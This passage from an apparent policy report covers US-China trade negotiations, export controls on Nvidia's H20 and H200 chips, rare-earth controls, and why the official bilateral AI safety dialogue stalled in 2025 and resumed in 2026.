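In a narrow sense Washington gave up little, because it had imposed all the cancelled controls only a few weeks earlier so that it could offer to cancel them. But it had justified them on security grounds and then withdrew them in exchange for magnets, which made it harder to insist that other security controls were not negotiable. Geoffrey Gertz, a former National Security Council official quoted by TTNews, said the United States had "opened the door to negotiating away export controls" and that China would keep pushing. In one earlier case, in 2018, Trump lifted a sales ban on ZTE, a Chinese telecommunications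 company, at Xi's request during trade negotiations between the two countries.

### The return of the H20

Nvidia announced on 14 July that it would resume selling the H20 in China and that the US government had assured it of licences. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, had met Trump a few days before. AMD also expected to resume sales of its MI308.

American officials presented the decision to lift export curbs on Nvidia's H20 chips as part of the trade settlement. Lutnick told Reuters, "We put that in the trade deal with the magnets", in a report carried by The Sun (Malaysia). Bessent said the United States had used the H20 as a negotiating chip "in Geneva and in London", according to Export Compliance Daily's *US to Lift Export Curbs on Nvidia's H20 Chips to China* (2025). David Sacks, Trump's adviser on AI, called the reversal "part of the overall trade negotiation".

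China denied this on 18 July. In a statement translated in Pekingnology's *U.S. greenlighted H20 chips export on its own initiative, China says* (2025), MOFCOM said that by early July the United States had already lifted the restrictions discussed in London, and that it had since "taken the initiative" to allow Nvidia's H20. Geopolitechs' *The third day of Jensen Huang’s visit to Beijing* concludes that the London terms covered software, ethane and engines but not the H20. MOFCOM also wanted Washington to correct the Huawei guidance.

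The Chinese account fits the June evidence better. Hassett had excluded the H20 as the London talks began, Bessent had told the Senate that there was no such trade, and TTNews reported that high-end chips were not under negotiation. Each government also had a motive for the account it gave in July. American officials could defend an unpopular concession by saying they had made it in exchange for magnets. Denying the trade let Chinese officials avoid owing a concession for a chip they had not publicly requested. But Bessent and Lutnick were in the London talks, and they may have hinted at a later relaxation without putting it in writing. According to Fortune (2025), Chinese pressure over rare earths had probably played a role.

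The administration had other reasons for allowing sales. Bessent argued that Huawei already made an equivalent chip, so a ban would only reduce Nvidia's sales and push Chinese customers towards domestic suppliers. Lutnick wanted to sell China enough chips for its developers to "get addicted to the American technology stack". Huang had been making a similar argument for months, saying that Nvidia's software tools would remain the world standard if Chinese engineers kept using them.

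Officials also changed how they described the H20. Bessent had called it "very upper-end" in June, but in July Sacks called it "heavily deprecated" and Lutnick said it was only Nvidia's "fourth-best" chip. John Moolenaar, the Republican chairman of the House committee on China, disagreed with the later descriptions and said the H20 had played a significant part in DeepSeek's rise. Both views had some basis, because the chip combined modest computing power with fast memory.

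In August Nvidia and AMD agreed to pay the US government 15 per cent of their revenue from selling these chips to China, and the Commerce Department began issuing H20 licences on 8 August, as DW reported. Trump said he had first asked for 20 per cent and that Huang had negotiated him down, according to Fortune (2025). The US Constitution forbids taxes on exports, so the arrangement raised legal as well as strategic questions.

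Critics accused the administration of trading national security for money. Bessent replied that the H20 raised no security issue, as Export Compliance Daily (2025) reported on 14 August. If he was right, the April restriction had little justification except as leverage. But the government had warned in April about supercomputers, and the 15 per cent payment did nothing to reduce that danger if the warning was correct.

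Senator Jeanne Shaheen asked Lutnick in a letter what, if anything, the administration had obtained from China for relaxing the controls (Shaheen (2025)). Officials had publicly cited only magnets, which China had agreed to release before the H20 decision. The officials mentioned no Chinese commitment on how buyers would use the chips or on the safety of the models they would run. Christopher Padilla, a former Commerce Department official quoted by Export Compliance Daily, said China had tried for more than 40 years to make security controls negotiable and had "finally succeeded". He also doubted that American allies would keep restricting their own sales of chipmaking equipment if Washington was willing to trade such controls away.

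### Stockholm, Madrid and the affiliates rule

At the next round, in Stockholm, the negotiators agreed to keep the tariff cuts in place, and the White House's *Joint Statement on U.S.-China Economic and Trade Meeting in Stockholm* (2025) gave both governments until 12 August to put this into effect. The extension ran to 10 November. At the following round, in Madrid, they reached an outline agreement on TikTok, whose Chinese owner had to sell the app's US business under American law. On the second day of the Madrid talks, China's market regulator announced that it had found Nvidia in breach of the conditions of its 2020 purchase of Mellanox.

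Two weeks later BIS made the largest change to the Entity List in years, closing the gap that had let Chinese groups trade through unlisted subsidiaries. The affiliates rule, in force from 29 September, extended the restrictions to any company at least 50 per cent owned by listed organisations. BIS added stakes together, so a firm owned 30 per cent by one listed company and 25 per cent by another faced the same restrictions as its owners, even though it was not listed itself.

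The rule now required exporters, rather than BIS, to find out who owned their customers. Officials had drafted it by June and debated when to issue it without upsetting the trade talks, according to TTNews. MOFCOM complained that the United States had introduced a series of new restrictions within weeks of the Madrid meeting.

### China's October controls and the 100 per cent tariff threat

On 9 October MOFCOM announced much broader controls on rare earths. It added five more of the metals to the licensing system. Again following American practice, it also claimed authority for the first time over goods that foreign factories made with Chinese rare earths. A foreign company would need a Chinese licence to export certain products if Chinese rare earths made up as little as 0.1 per cent of the products' value.

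Under the new rules, MOFCOM would also decide case by case whether to approve exports of rare earths meant for making advanced chips or for research on AI with potential military uses. BIS had cited the same concern about military use when it restricted Nvidia's processors.

The ten days between the affiliates rule and this announcement were too short to design such a detailed system, so Chinese officials must have prepared much of it earlier. RUSI's *Xi-Trump Pause on Rare-Earths Tariff Shields AI Bubble Temporarily*, a commentary from a British defence think tank, describes the controls as the product of a strategy developed over many years. The American rule may have determined when China used them.

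Trump responded by threatening an additional 100 per cent tariff and export controls on "any and all critical software", according to NBC News (*U.S. will 'neither be commanded nor controlled' by China, Bessent says*). He never imposed the tariff, and RUSI says markets had doubted that he would, seeing it as a bargaining position ahead of his meeting with Xi.

### The Busan truce

Bessent, Greer and He settled the terms in Kuala Lumpur, and the presidents confirmed them in Busan four days later. The governments issued no joint text, but their two separate announcements agree on the central exchange. The United States suspended the affiliates rule for one year, and China suspended its 9 October controls for the same period, according to the Chinese Ministry of Commerce's *MOFCOM Spokesperson’s Remarks on the Outcomes of China-U.S. Economic and Trade Consultations*. The United States also halved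 its fentanyl tariff to 10 per cent, cutting the total new tariff from 30 to 20 per cent, and each side suspended its port fees on the other's ships. The affiliates rule would return automatically on 10 November 2026 unless BIS issued a further rule, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's analysis, *United States and China Reach Trade Agreement*.

The American account includes broader commitments on rare earths. According to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Strikes Deal on Economic and Trade Relations* (2025), China would issue general licences, valid for repeated shipments, for rare earths, gallium, germanium, antimony and graphite. The White House called this the "de facto removal of controls China imposed since 2023". It also said China would end its investigations of American semiconductor companies, which would include the Nvidia case.

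China Briefing's *US and China Reach Trade Concessions Following Trump-Xi Meeting* (2025) noted that Beijing had confirmed the American commitments but not some of those attributed to China, such as ending the investigations. In mid-November, Bloomberg's *China and US Still to Agree on Rare Earth Deal* (2025) reported that the two sides were still negotiating the general licences. China suspended its December 2024 ban on selling gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States but kept its April 2025 licensing requirements. By May 2026, the White House had dropped its claim that China would effectively eliminate the controls, according to Benchmark Mineral Intelligence's *China's rare earth export controls show little sign of easing* (2026).

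The truce suspended only the newest restrictions on each side, and the governments could reimpose them. The older American controls remained in force. BIS still required licences for the most powerful AI chips, high-bandwidth memory and chipmaking equipment, and kept Huawei, Zhipu and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence on its Entity List.

### What the Busan accounts said about AI

China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs mentioned AI once in its readout, *President Xi Jinping Meets with U.S. President Donald J. Trump in Busan* (2025). According to the readout, Xi saw "good potential" for joint work on illegal immigration, telecom fraud, money laundering, AI and infectious diseases, and said the responsible departments should strengthen "dialogue and exchanges". The ministry attributed the remark to Xi alone and did not mention the risks of AI, the nuclear statement or the 2024 Geneva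 dialogue.

The White House fact sheet mentions neither AI nor AI chips, but it is a list of trade commitments, not a full account of the meeting. Trump told reporters afterwards that he and Xi had discussed chips, though not Nvidia's newest line, Blackwell, and that China would talk to Nvidia about buying chips.

Xi's sentence still left room for talks on AI, because he had named it as a subject for official contact while the trade dispute was easing. But the Chinese readout does not include the complaints about chip controls or technological containment that had accompanied his remarks on AI at Woodside and Lima. By then, his negotiators could raise those complaints in the separate trade talks, with rare earths as leverage.

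### The H200 and China's reluctance to buy

On 8 December 2025 Trump announced on social media that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved customers in China, with 25 per cent of the proceeds going to the US government. He said he had informed Xi, who "responded positively". Blackwell and its successor, Rubin, remained excluded.

This was a much larger concession than allowing H20 sales. The H200 calculates at the same speed as the H100, so its TPP is also 15,824, more than three times the main limit of 4,800 and nearly seven times the H20's score. It also has more memory than the H100. BIS had written its rules to keep chips of this class out of China. Neither government announced any Chinese concession in return.

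Beijing had been discouraging Chinese companies from buying even the H20. On 31 July, about two weeks after Washington agreed to reopen sales, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain whether the chip contained a "back door" through which someone could track it or switch it off. Nvidia denied this. Officials then reportedly urged companies to avoid the H20, particularly for government work. In September, they reportedly told large technology firms to stop testing and ordering the RTX Pro 6000D, another Nvidia chip made for China.

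Nvidia sold about $50 million worth of H20s in the quarter that ended in October. Its sales in China had totaled $17 billion in the financial year before the restrictions. The reluctance to buy came from the Chinese government rather than the companies, which had been keen. Reuters reported in July that Chinese firms were scrambling to place orders and that ByteDance and Tencent were submitting applications.

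The Chinese government's reluctance to let companies buy the H20 suggests that its long complaint about chip controls was not only a request for chips. Security fears may explain part of the reluctance, since some members of Congress wanted to require location tracking in exported processors. Lutnick's remark about addiction also reportedly offended senior Chinese officials. The government had a clear industrial motive too, because every H20 that a Chinese company bought was an order that Huawei or another domestic designer did not get. In the summer, Chinese negotiators reportedly asked for looser controls on high-bandwidth memory, which would have helped those designers make better chips.

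China could object to the US ban on the H20 and still not want its companies to depend on the chip. Refusing the H20 also strengthened China's bargaining position by making the chip less valuable as something to trade for magnets, and perhaps by encouraging Washington to offer a better one. The H200 was harder to refuse because Chinese suppliers could not match it in quantity. After Trump's announcement, Chinese regulators reportedly considered allowing limited purchases by companies that could explain why Chinese chips were inadequate. By the end of December, they had not publicly approved any purchases.

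## Why the official AI dialogue did not meet in 2025

American and Chinese trade negotiators met five times in 2025, but the officials who had discussed AI in Geneva in May 2024 did not meet again. The Biden administration had said it wanted a second round, but none took place in the eight months between the first and Trump's inauguration on 20 January 2025. Neither the tariffs of 2025 nor Trump's view of AI safety can explain those eight months of delay, so the stall probably had more than one cause.

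### The evidence that no round met

Neither government announced that it had suspended or ended the dialogue, and the official evidence that no round met in 2025 is indirect. Both governments published readouts the day after the Geneva meeting, but neither published one for a second round. In May 2026, shortly before Trump visited Beijing, a senior American official told reporters that the White House wanted "to open up a conversation" with China about AI and had not yet decided what form the channel would take (Los Angeles Times, *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk*). After the visit, Chinese foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun announced that the two presidents had agreed to hold an intergovernmental dialogue on AI (Xinhua, *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI*, 2026). Neither official referred to talks already under way.

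Specialists are more explicit that the dialogue did not meet in 2025. *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*, from the Beijing consultancy Concordia AI's newsletter, AI Safety in China, describes a "two year freeze" on direct engagement over AI safety. It also reports that Zhao Hai of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences called in January 2026 for the two governments to revive their official dialogue. That same month, Sullivan urged them to "get started" on sustained diplomacy. No one with access to either government has hinted at a secret round, though one is conceivable.

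### The American case: China came for chips

Several former American officials link the problems with the talks to the export controls. Julian Gewirtz, who was senior director for China at Biden's National Security Council, recalls in ChinaTalk's *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?* that Beijing gave the first American proposals for AI talks "the cold shoulder", partly because it was unhappy about the controls. Sullivan told the Los Angeles Times that Chinese officials tend to see any American initiative to limit a capability "as being a trap".

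The American complaint is that China treated a meeting on safety as a chance to bargain over technology. Four people who attended in Geneva said the Chinese delegation turned quickly to export controls, and Singer believes its members were there to get the controls lifted. A month after the meeting, China-US Focus reported, without naming a source, that the Chinese representatives had tried to reverse the tightening of American limits and had proposed joint research and development on AI instead. American officials had publicly ruled out joint research four days before the meeting, so if the report is right, the United States had already refused both things China wanted.

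American officials saw a risk in joint research because it would have given Chinese researchers some access to American work, although such research is a common way for governments to begin cooperating and proposing it does not prove bad faith. They had a similar worry about trading chips for safety commitments. A government cannot easily recover chips after exporting them, and it may never find out whether another country has kept a promise to restrain its AI models. Singer opposed such a deal again in 2026, even though he wanted the official talks to resume.

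The Los Angeles Times describes a further American suspicion, that Beijing obtains easier terms by presenting itself as the weaker party. Many in Washington believe it did so when it joined the World Trade Organization and again when it negotiated with the Obama administration over hacking. Daniel Remler, who led AI policy at Biden's State Department and took part in the Geneva talks, told the newspaper that the Trump administration needed to approach AI diplomacy with China with "clear-eyed expectations".

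### The Chinese case: safety and containment look alike

Chinese scholars reply that the United States has made its own safety proposals hard to believe. Washington asks China to discuss limits on the most powerful AI systems while withholding the chips needed to build them. Either policy would leave China with weaker AI if it worked, so Chinese officials cannot be sure whether a given American proposal is meant to improve safety or to hold China back.

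Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University, who has taken part in unofficial talks with Americans, told Laurie Chen of Reuters in May 2026 that China probably hopes the United States will distinguish "between AI governance and technological containment". The Communist Party's main journal was harsher that month, describing Western AI measures as a "systematic ecosystem blockade". According to a summary by AI Safety in China, Cai Cuihong of Fudan University thinks that acceptable cooperation would involve exchanging information about safety incidents and testing methods on equal terms, and that China would not accept "being folded passively" into rules that the United States had written alone. She also warned against using AI security as a general excuse to restrict civilian AI, cloud services or scientific exchange.

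The suspicion has some basis in what Americans have written. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in the Brookings Institution paper *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, quote Chris McGuire, a former Biden official, who hoped that safety agreements would place "some constraints on China's development of AI". He would also have accepted modest limits on American capabilities. But he supports tighter export controls to keep the American lead as large as possible, and a Chinese official who read both proposals could reasonably wonder whether they were really separate. MacCarthy and Schonander think Washington should avoid this problem by keeping export controls out of the safety talks and by not using the talks to hold back Chinese models.

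Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI told Chen that the two governments were at an impasse: one sees AI as a dangerous technology whose spread it must contain, while the other sees containment as an attack on a technology with uses throughout the economy. This disagreement can spoil a meeting even if both governments are sincere.

### Whether the controls kept Beijing away

All of this helps explain why the two delegations talked past each other in Geneva, but it explains less well why they did not meet again. China agreed at Woodside to hold the talks, and attended them in Geneva, while Washington was tightening the controls. Gewirtz recalls that Beijing's attitude softened even though Washington did not ease the controls. He says Chinese leaders came to see little risk in discussing AI and noticed that other countries expected the two strongest AI powers to show some leadership.

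In August 2024, with the controls still in place, China agreed to a second round "at an appropriate time". Xinhua (2024) reported this in the same sentence as a call between military commanders, which took place within weeks. Beijing could evidently arrange a sensitive conversation with Washington during the chip dispute when both sides wanted it soon.

No Chinese official publicly gave the chip controls as the reason for not meeting, although China had publicly blamed arms sales to Taiwan when it suspended the arms control talks. Sun and Cai made their criticisms in 2026 while recommending cooperation, and neither argued that China should stay away from the talks until the United States lifted its restrictions.

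The phrase "an appropriate time" did allow Chinese officials to wait, however, and their resentment over chips may have encouraged them to. The large package of controls in December 2024 would have made an early meeting even less attractive. But by then, more than three months had passed since the August agreement, and the two governments had not announced a date.

Washington relaxed some of its chip restrictions in 2025, reopening sales of the H20 in July and announcing in December that it would allow the H200. If these restrictions had been the main obstacle to the dialogue, one might expect some movement on it in the second half of the year. The only sign was Xi's brief remark in Busan, as the trade truce took effect, that the two countries could work together on AI. This gives little support to the idea that the restrictions were holding up the dialogue, though the test is imperfect because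 most of the controls remained and Beijing had by then begun to discourage companies from buying the H20.

### Beijing's slower timetable

Another reason for the delay in 2024, according to Sullivan, was that Chinese leaders did not think the matter was urgent. He told the Los Angeles Times that Xi and Wang Yi were convinced, at least in principle, that the two countries had to cooperate on AI. But he judged their "level of urgency" to be considerably lower than Washington's, and thought they expected the process to develop over a long time.

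The difference came partly from what each country expected AI to become. Leading American companies were trying to build artificial general intelligence, or AGI, usually understood as a system that can do any intellectual task a person can. American officials therefore worried about systems that might pursue their own aims or escape human control. Chinese policy focused on using AI in factories, hospitals and public services. Scott Kennedy of CSIS told the newspaper that the Chinese see "multiple races" rather than one. A long discussion about losing control of AI would have seemed premature to officials with that outlook.

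Remler doubts that the Chinese were so uninterested. He points out that Chinese engineers follow American AI closely, and that the heads of leading Chinese laboratories have openly complained that they lack the computing power to compete at the frontier. If he is right, some of the apparent indifference was a negotiating posture, or a way to present having fewer chips as an advantage. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, acknowledged the suspicion in Washington that China might be hiding an AGI programme, but the newspaper reported that most insiders believe Beijing's guidance to its companies reflects its real priorities.

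Chinese policy documents fit that reading. Two bodies under the Cyberspace Administration of China, one of the agencies that attended the Geneva talks, issued the first version of China's AI Safety and Governance Framework in 2024. Sheehan told ChinaTalk that it contained very little about the dangers Americans usually mean by AI safety. The second version, in 2025, gave more space to misuse of AI, loss of control and job losses. In September 2025, Sheehan asked people involved about the safety passages, and they told him that the subject was on the agenda but they did not yet know what they thought about it.

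This explanation fits the first eight months well, since a government that was still working out its position and was suspicious of American proposals had no reason to hurry. It also explains why the nuclear statement took so long to negotiate, though China had little obvious reason to object to its substance. American officials did not push very hard for the second round either, and as the November election approached, a meeting with an outgoing administration would have been worth less to China. There is no direct evidence that Beijing decided to wait for the election result.

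Low Chinese urgency is a weaker explanation for 2025, when Chinese interest in the risks of advanced AI was growing. Singer cites the Shanghai AI Lab, which developed its own tests for extreme risks. Jack Clark, a co-founder of the American company Anthropic, considered the lab's results similar to his company's. The American government had changed by the time Chinese institutions were taking up the questions that the Americans had brought to Geneva.

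### Washington's loss of interest

Sullivan says that he urged the incoming Trump team to continue the dialogue but that they "didn't seem particularly interested". Gewirtz says that Vice-President JD Vance and other senior officials openly mocked AI safety, and that this made talks with China impossible because "the United States didn't even want it".

Both men served Biden and have an interest in showing that their successors dropped something valuable. But their account is consistent with what the new administration said in public. On 11 February 2025, Vance told an international AI summit in Paris that he had come to talk about AI's opportunities, not its safety. The summit series had begun in Britain in 2023 with safety as its main subject. Vance also warned other governments against relying on AI from authoritarian states, and the United States declined to sign the closing declaration,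 which China signed.

The Paris summit mattered to the bilateral talks because the US government had always justified them by the risks of advanced AI, which were almost all the Biden administration had wanted to discuss in Geneva. Once the US government stopped treating safety as a priority, it no longer had a reason to continue the talks.

The White House published its AI Action Plan that July. The plan's main theme was winning a global competition in AI, and it called for stricter enforcement of export controls and for countering Chinese influence in the international bodies that govern the technology. It did not propose talks with Beijing. MacCarthy and Schonander note that the plan also promoted open models, which anyone can download and modify, for their "geostrategic value". The Biden administration had reported a year earlier that users can alter such models without the developer's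 knowledge, which makes it hard to keep safeguards in place.

The plan also recommended that the government test the most advanced models for national security risks, including whether they could help with cyberattacks and weapons. Officials were therefore willing to study some of the dangers their predecessors had raised in Geneva, and Gewirtz goes slightly too far when he describes the administration as dismissing AI safety entirely. But officials treated these dangers as a matter for American agencies and companies, and saw China mainly as a competitor.

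That view had wide support in Washington. Aalok Mehta, who directs the Wadhwani AI Center at CSIS, told the Los Angeles Times in May 2026 that there was still "almost no support from U.S. policymakers" for formal talks with China on governing AI. He attributed this to a belief that the AI race would have a single winner, which makes any pause to consult China look like a disadvantage.

In May 2024, a week after the Geneva meeting, RSIS warned that a second Trump administration might suspend the talks altogether. Trump's officials did not need to suspend them, because they had inherited a promise to meet again with no date set and could leave it alone. American indifference best explains the lack of a meeting after 20 January 2025, but it does not explain the months before.

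### Who should sit at the table

MacCarthy and Schonander, like Singer, blame much of what went wrong in Geneva on the choice of delegates. They say the Americans sent technical experts and the Chinese sent political and foreign policy officials, so the conversation drifted from the risks of AI to politics and trade.

The official record supports only part of this. The White House's *Statement from NSC Spokesperson Adrienne Watson on the U.S.-PRC Talks on AI* (2024) lists China's science ministry, industry ministry and internet regulator in the Chinese delegation. Between them, these agencies fund AI research and regulate AI products. Chhabra and Center, who led the American delegation, were themselves policy officials. MacCarthy and Schonander also describe the meeting as focused on military uses of AI, which matches neither government's published account. However, a list of agencies does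 not show who spoke, and an official from a science ministry may know little about testing advanced models, so Singer may still be right about the people even if China sent the relevant ministries.

A year after the Geneva talks, China used much the same team for a dialogue with Britain. *China and the UK Hold a Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence* (Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2025) lists the foreign ministry and the same four other agencies, which are the planning agency, the science and industry ministries and the internet regulator. Beijing seems to staff such meetings this way normally, so its choice of delegation in Geneva was probably not a deliberate slight.

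However, the head of the Chinese foreign ministry's arms control department led the talks with Britain, whereas the head of its department for North America and Oceania had led those in Geneva. The choice of a regional official for Geneva, rather than one who works on dangerous technologies, suggests that in 2024 Beijing saw the American AI talks as part of managing relations with Washington, in which the export controls were a standing grievance.

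The mismatched delegations at the first meeting do not explain why the second never happened. The two governments had seen how the first meeting went when they agreed, three months later, to hold another, and they could have changed the delegations for it. The mismatch looks more like a result of their different aims than a separate cause of the stall.

The two governments also had not settled who should attend, and replacing diplomats with engineers would not have been enough. In the United States, private companies build the most advanced systems and know the most about how they fail. Sullivan sees this as a major difference from nuclear arms control, where governments owned the weapons. In June 2024, a month after the Geneva talks, *The U.S.-China AI Dialogue Would Benefit From More Stakeholders* (Xu and Sun, 2024) called for much more collaboration between the two countries, including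 among people outside government. The United States made such collaboration harder in early 2025 when it added Zhipu and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, two of the Chinese organisations best placed to contribute, to its Entity List.

Technical experts at the talks might also have given away sensitive knowledge by describing their tests. An expert testing whether a model can help someone build a weapon has to know what help would be useful, and the test may reveal some of that. Sheehan told ChinaTalk that learning to test for a capability can indirectly help a developer build it. He still thought the two countries could share fairly general information about their methods, and that Americans would benefit if Chinese laboratories tested their own models better. Singer would let the two sides discuss how to organise "red teams", whose members try to make a model misbehave, but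 not the specific prompts they use to extract sensitive information.

Experience also affects how much people expect from such talks. In *How Trump and Xi Can Do AI Safety* (September 2026), Kimmel, a former American diplomat, asked seven former US officials who had taken part in government dialogues with China to rate twelve possible topics. They gave only two a better than even chance of meaningful progress: nuclear risk, and the use of new AI models to repair flaws in open-source software. People from the unofficial expert dialogues were more hopeful about nearly every topic. Both groups were small and drawn largely from Kimmel's own contacts, but the former officials' pessimism may help explain why the Americans who had wanted a second round in 2024 did not press harder for it.

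### The United Nations and a new AI organisation

China had other forums for its proposals on AI governance. In its readout from Geneva, it called the United Nations the "main channel" for governing AI. At a conference in Shanghai from 26 to 28 July 2025, which Premier Li Qiang opened, China proposed its own international body, the World AI Cooperation Organization. The Chinese foreign ministry's *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Guo Jiakun's Regular Press Conference on July 29, 2025* (2025) records that the conference also adopted an action plan for global AI governance.

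Beijing has reasons to prefer large forums. China-US Focus argued in 2024 that China wanted a stronger role for the UN partly to keep American companies and the US government from dominating the rules, and partly to appeal to developing countries that have no leading AI firms.

But a preference for wider forums did not stop China from holding its AI dialogue with Britain in Beijing on 20 May 2025, two months before the Shanghai conference. The new organisation also came much too late to explain the first eight months. Its timing is equally consistent with the reverse explanation, that China put more effort into global institutions because the American channel was inactive. Washington and Beijing published competing AI plans within a week of each other that July, and neither plan depended on the other country's agreement.

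Chinese scholars tend to treat the two levels as complementary. Sun proposed extending the nuclear statement to Britain, France and Russia and bringing it into the UN, while working out its details with the United States. Cai insisted that global governance must not become a closed club of a few powerful countries, but presented this as a principle for cooperation with Washington, not a substitute for it. AI Safety in China also describes an essay from the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, one of the country's oldest foreign policy think tanks, which argued that only China and the United States had the resources and influence to lead the world towards effective rules. All three pieces appeared in the week of Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026, when a new official dialogue was in prospect, so their writers had reason to stress compatibility. Still, there is little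 sign that support for the UN kept Beijing out of a second round.

### The pull of the trade negotiations

The idea that tariffs and rare earths left senior officials no time for AI has several weaknesses, and neither Sullivan nor Gewirtz mentions the trade talks among the reasons for the stall. The timing does fit for 2025, because Trump and Xi had a trade war to contain from February and the five rounds of negotiation occupied some of their most trusted officials.

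The trade and AI talks involved different officials. Bessent and He Lifeng led the trade negotiations, while the AI meeting in Geneva had needed only a senior director at the National Security Council and a department head at the Chinese foreign ministry. Officials at that level did not need to attend the trade rounds in London or Stockholm. China's foreign ministry held its AI dialogue with Britain nine days after the first trade round ended. Unofficial contacts between Chinese and American experts also continued. CISS's *The 13th China–U.S. Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence and International Security Successfully Held* describes participants building on the Lima meeting to discuss AI and nuclear weapons, a subject on which their governments had already agreed to one sentence.

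The trade war may also have strained relations too much for the dialogue to meet. Kimmel lists several earlier dialogues that were disrupted by a crisis. China suspended talks on military matters, law enforcement and climate change after Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the House of Representatives, visited Taiwan in 2022. In the spring of 2025, with tariffs above 100 per cent, both governments would have found it hard to send a delegation to discuss a shared interest in safety. This could explain why the dialogue did not meet in April and perhaps May. It explains the later months less well, because by the summer the two countries had a truce and were settling other disputes, including the future of TikTok.

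The trade talks may also have taken over the part of the AI dialogue that China cared about most. If Chinese officials had valued the Geneva meeting largely as a chance to complain about export controls, the trade talks were a better place to do so from May 2025, because China could use rare earths as a bargaining tool there. This is an inference from the structure of the two sets of talks, and no official has described such a shift as a decision.

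Giving chips a forum of their own could have made safety talks easier, because American officials had complained that chips crowded out the discussion of risk. Kimmel makes this argument for later rounds, writing that economic channels already deal with export controls and that the subject "should stay there". But the Trump administration showed no interest in using this opportunity in 2025.

### How the explanations fit together

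The most plausible explanation for the lack of a second round before January 2025 is that Beijing was cautious and Washington did not press it. Beijing was in no hurry to discuss dangers that it considered distant, and the chip controls gave it a reason to distrust the United States, which was proposing the discussion. The Biden administration wanted a second round but put its effort into the nuclear statement, so time could run out without either government refusing to meet.

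After January 2025, American indifference was probably enough by itself to keep the dialogue from meeting, so it is impossible to know how China would have answered a serious invitation. Its officials might have demanded chips again, insisted on a larger role for the UN, or agreed. Xi's remark in Busan and China's dialogue with Britain suggest that they would have come, but the remark was a general expression of interest that committed China to very little.

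Later events favour this account but do not settle the matter. In April 2026 Anthropic announced that its new model, Claude Mythos, had found previously unknown flaws in software, and Washington began to take the dangers of advanced AI more seriously. Within six weeks the two presidents had agreed to restart official talks, while the United States still restricted China's access to its best chips and to chipmaking equipment. By then, the controls evidently did not prevent the two sides from agreeing to talk. But Sullivan believes that Mythos had also raised China's sense of urgency, so the episode does not show that Beijing would have been equally willing a year earlier.

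## The return of AI talks through the trade channel, January to October 2026

In 2026 the United States and China added AI to the trade channel that Scott Bessent and He Lifeng had led since 2025. Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing in May that their governments would hold talks on AI, and the trade negotiators first held them in New York on 20 September. The presidents met at the White House four days later, and their governments then announced a standing AI dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents.

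### Mythos and the fear of cyberattacks

Early in the year, the calls for official talks came from outside the two governments. Sullivan and Zhao Hai called for them in January. In February Fu Ying, a former Chinese vice-minister of foreign affairs, urged cooperation on catastrophic AI risks at the Munich Security Conference, according to AI Safety in China. The US government's interest revived only after Anthropic announced Mythos in April.

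Anthropic said the model had found "thousands" of major vulnerabilities in operating systems and other software, Chen reported for Reuters. A vulnerability is a flaw that an attacker can use to enter or control a system. Defenders can use such a model to find and repair these flaws, but criminals with a similar model could find them first. Banks and governments around the world hurried to fix their software.

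The US Treasury, which oversees financial stability, was responsible for much of this work. Bessent said his department was helping the 11 largest American banks repair their systems and would help smaller banks too, according to Lawder of Reuters. Bessent expected similar jumps in ability from Google's and OpenAI's models. Singer thought Chinese models would probably catch up soon, and pointed out that people could misuse a model from either San Francisco or Shenzhen to cause catastrophic harm anywhere.

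Both countries feared attacks, but Chinese observers also worried about American control of the best defensive tool. Anthropic had given selected organisations early access to Mythos but had excluded China, so Chinese companies could not use it to find flaws in their own systems. Chen reported a warning from the market research firm IDC China that this might deepen a "generational gap" between Chinese and Western cyber defences. MacCarthy and Schonander did not want the talks to cover access to American models.

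Officials told the Los Angeles Times that the two governments had quietly discussed an emergency channel before Trump left for Beijing, and that alarm over Mythos in both capitals had prompted the discussions (*Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk*).

### Why the Treasury took charge

Reuters reported on 6 May, citing The Wall Street Journal, that Bessent was leading the American side of the proposed talks and that Beijing had not yet chosen his counterpart. A week later, a source briefed on China's approach told Chen that Beijing had suggested a formal dialogue led by Bessent and Liao Min, the vice finance minister. Liao had met Treasury officials in the economic working group under Biden.

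Neither government publicly explained the choice. Bessent was an obvious candidate because he was already dealing with Mythos on behalf of the banks. He also had regular access to senior Chinese officials through the trade negotiations, whereas the 2024 Geneva talks had left no working group to revive. China could expect the Treasury to be more receptive to its economic complaints than the National Security Council staff who had led the earlier talks, though no Chinese official has given this as a reason.

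The drawback was that neither the US Treasury nor China's finance ministry specialises in AI, which Chen gave as one reason expectations were low. The delegation Trump took to Beijing did include someone who worked on AI, his main technology policy adviser, Michael Kratsios.

### What the Beijing summit agreed

Trump visited China from 13 to 15 May. American officials had told Chen that Trump would put AI at the forefront of his talks with Xi, which no president had done before, but that substantive commitments were unlikely. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) on the summit does not mention AI. It lists 200 Boeing aircraft, at least $17 billion a year in farm purchases and a Chinese promise to address shortages of rare earths. It also announces two new bodies, a Board of Trade to manage trade in "non-sensitive goods" and a Board of Investment.

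The written confirmation of the AI agreement came from China's foreign ministry, which announced on 19 May that the two presidents had held constructive exchanges on AI and agreed to an intergovernmental dialogue, Xinhua reported. The ministry gave no agenda, date or list of agencies.

The American account comes mostly from Bessent's interviews. According to AI Safety in China, he ranked forthcoming talks on "AI protocols" among the summit's three most important achievements, along with those on trade and investment. The talks were meant to keep the most powerful models away from "non-state actors", such as criminals and terrorists. Semafor quotes him calling the two countries "AI superpowers" that would work out best practices for doing so.

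This was a convenient place to start because neither government had to accuse the other of anything. But it left out the attacks each feared from the other, and the White House's charge that China was stealing American AI laboratories' intellectual property on an industrial scale. It was also hard to reconcile with the American government's support for open models, which criminal groups can also download. MacCarthy and Schonander would keep policy on open models out of the talks too. That would make agreement easier, but it would leave out one of the simplest ways for such groups to get a capable system.

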